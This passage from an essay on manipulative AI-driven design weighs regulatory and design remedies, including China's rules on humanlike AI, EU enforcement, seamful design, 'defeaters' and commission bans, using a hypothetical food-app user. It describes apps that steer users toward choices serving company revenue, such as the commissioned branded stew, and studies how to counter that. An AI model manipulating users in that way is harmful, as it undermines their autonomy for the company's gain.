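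China's rules for AI services that behave like people took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have prohibited providers from using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. It would also have required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reported that the two companies planned to switch off these agents. Switching off a product stops it from manipulating anyone, but it also removes an option that some users valued. It is too early to tell whether people who use the remaining services have more control over their decisions.

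### Enforcement so far

National authorities have been able to enforce the AI Act's ban on manipulation since 2 August 2025. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* says that each country's market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes the resulting system as highly fragmented. No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(a) by early October 2026. This could equally mean that companies are complying, that significant harm is hard to prove or that the authorities are still organising themselves.

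The Digital Services Act has led to more enforcement. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros, partly because its blue checkmark misled users about whether X had verified an account. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke other parts of the law, citing features such as endless scrolling and a highly personalised recommender. The TikTok case is closer to hypernudging, since X's checkmark looked the same to everybody and investigators didn't need to reconstruct what an individual user had seen and why.

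### Making the device visible again

Laws against manipulation depend on somebody noticing it. Susser argues in *Invisible Influence* that designers make manipulation harder to notice by trying to create a seamless experience. The designer Don Norman wrote that people should notice a tool only when it breaks. This is good advice for simple tools such as hammers, but when a device selects its users' options, users cannot question the selection if they have stopped noticing it.

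One of Susser's examples resembles Mara's app. When users had walked less than usual, Garmin's fitness app showed them a graph and a list of "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. In another example, Uber's app showed drivers a coloured map of high demand with the exact extra pay. In October 2015, Uber removed the figures but kept the colours, so that drivers might still follow the map out of habit.

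Susser proposes making designs "seamful" at times, so that they reveal how the system is influencing the user even if this spoils the experience. Uber's app might have told drivers that the colours no longer guaranteed a particular rate. Mara's app might show that a dish moved from nine-hundredth place to first because of a commission. Susser doesn't test such designs or think they are enough alone. He also wants companies to disclose their systems' purpose and methods, and to accept a strict duty of care to advance users' interests.

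Danaher proposes a right to attentional protection out of a similar concern. Companies must capture people's attention to influence them, so he suggests protecting attention itself. He draws on the legal scholar Jasper Tran, who pointed out that many legal doctrines already do this in part. For example, informed consent laws require people to attend to some facts and leave them free to ignore others. The right might cover the six o'clock alert that trains Mara to open the app. But it is still only a proposal, with no settled test for which alerts would violate it, and Susser's visible designs would also require her attention.

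### Separate roles and warnings of failure

A user may see that a device is influencing her and still not know when to distrust it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) proposes "defeaters", signals that give someone a reason to doubt a particular output. One kind warns that the case is unlike those the system learned from. Another supplies a fact the system ignores. The paper's example is NarxCare, software that estimates whether a patient may be addicted to opioids. It counts painkillers the patient bought for a pet, so a second program could point out prescriptions from a vet.

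In Mara's app, a defeater might warn her that few people in its data take her new medicine. This is more useful than a general notice that AI makes mistakes, because it tells her which evening to be careful. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for defeaters is still lacking, but they favour them partly because tests have found that popular methods for explaining AI output do little or nothing to improve users' decisions. Defeaters address error better than conflicts of interest, since the app may be working as the company intends when it recommends the branded stew.

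The same paper suggests limiting the device's role. People are bad at correcting a system that does their whole task, so designers should give them work of their own. In one study, consultants' problem-solving work was 23% lower in quality when a language model wrote the first draft. By contrast, in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. This saved work and improved detection. Similarly, drivers who steered for themselves while the car guided them through the wheel and pedal reacted no more slowly than usual.

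These tests of separate roles are encouraging, but they measured performance, not whether the AI steered anyone. A radiologist is also trained to reach an independent judgement. Mara could write down a dinner before seeing the app's six suggestions, but some evenings she uses the app because she doesn't want to think of one. Buijsman and colleagues also recommend regular practice without AI, as pilots practise without automation. They know of no evidence on whether this practice helps people recognise when an AI system is failing.

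Designers could test remedies more directly. *Design for Human Autonomy* (Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking whether prototypes protect the intended value and monitoring products after release. It also describes an experimental framework for comparing people's stated attitudes to privacy with their choices in neutral and manipulative settings. Mara's company could ask customers what they want before they open the app, then check whether more of those who wanted soup order it when the app shows a warning than when it doesn't.

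### Who has to do the work

Disclosure and friction both leave users to protect themselves. If each of Mara's twelve apps showed her one useful notice a day and she read each for twenty seconds, she would spend four minutes a day on notices, or about 24 hours a year. She would probably learn to tap them away, and the company could then cite her taps as proof that she knew. Warnings had little effect in the experiments on writing assistants, and in Yang's study, openly questioning users' decisions led many of them to send nothing.

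Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who could see it better. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Software may not respond to disclosure as these human advisers did, but the designers and managers who set its rankings might.

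Buijsman and colleagues could reply that they want selective friction, since a rare warning at the right moment barely inconveniences the user. That is fair where the danger is an occasional error, but if the company's interests differ from Mara's every evening, she would need a warning every evening.

Susser's duty of care puts the burden on the company instead. He would require systems that advance users' interests "beyond any doubt", which is probably too strict, since nobody can be certain which dinner is best for Mara. A narrower rule could remove the company's conflict of interest. From 2013, Britain stopped financial advisers from taking commission on the retail investments they recommended. A review for the regulator found that sales of products that had paid high commissions then fell, although there were concerns that people with small savings might struggle to afford advice. A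 similar ban would remove the company's reason to prefer the branded stew, without requiring Mara to read anything. But she might have to pay a subscription, and the software could still learn to do whatever kept her subscribed.
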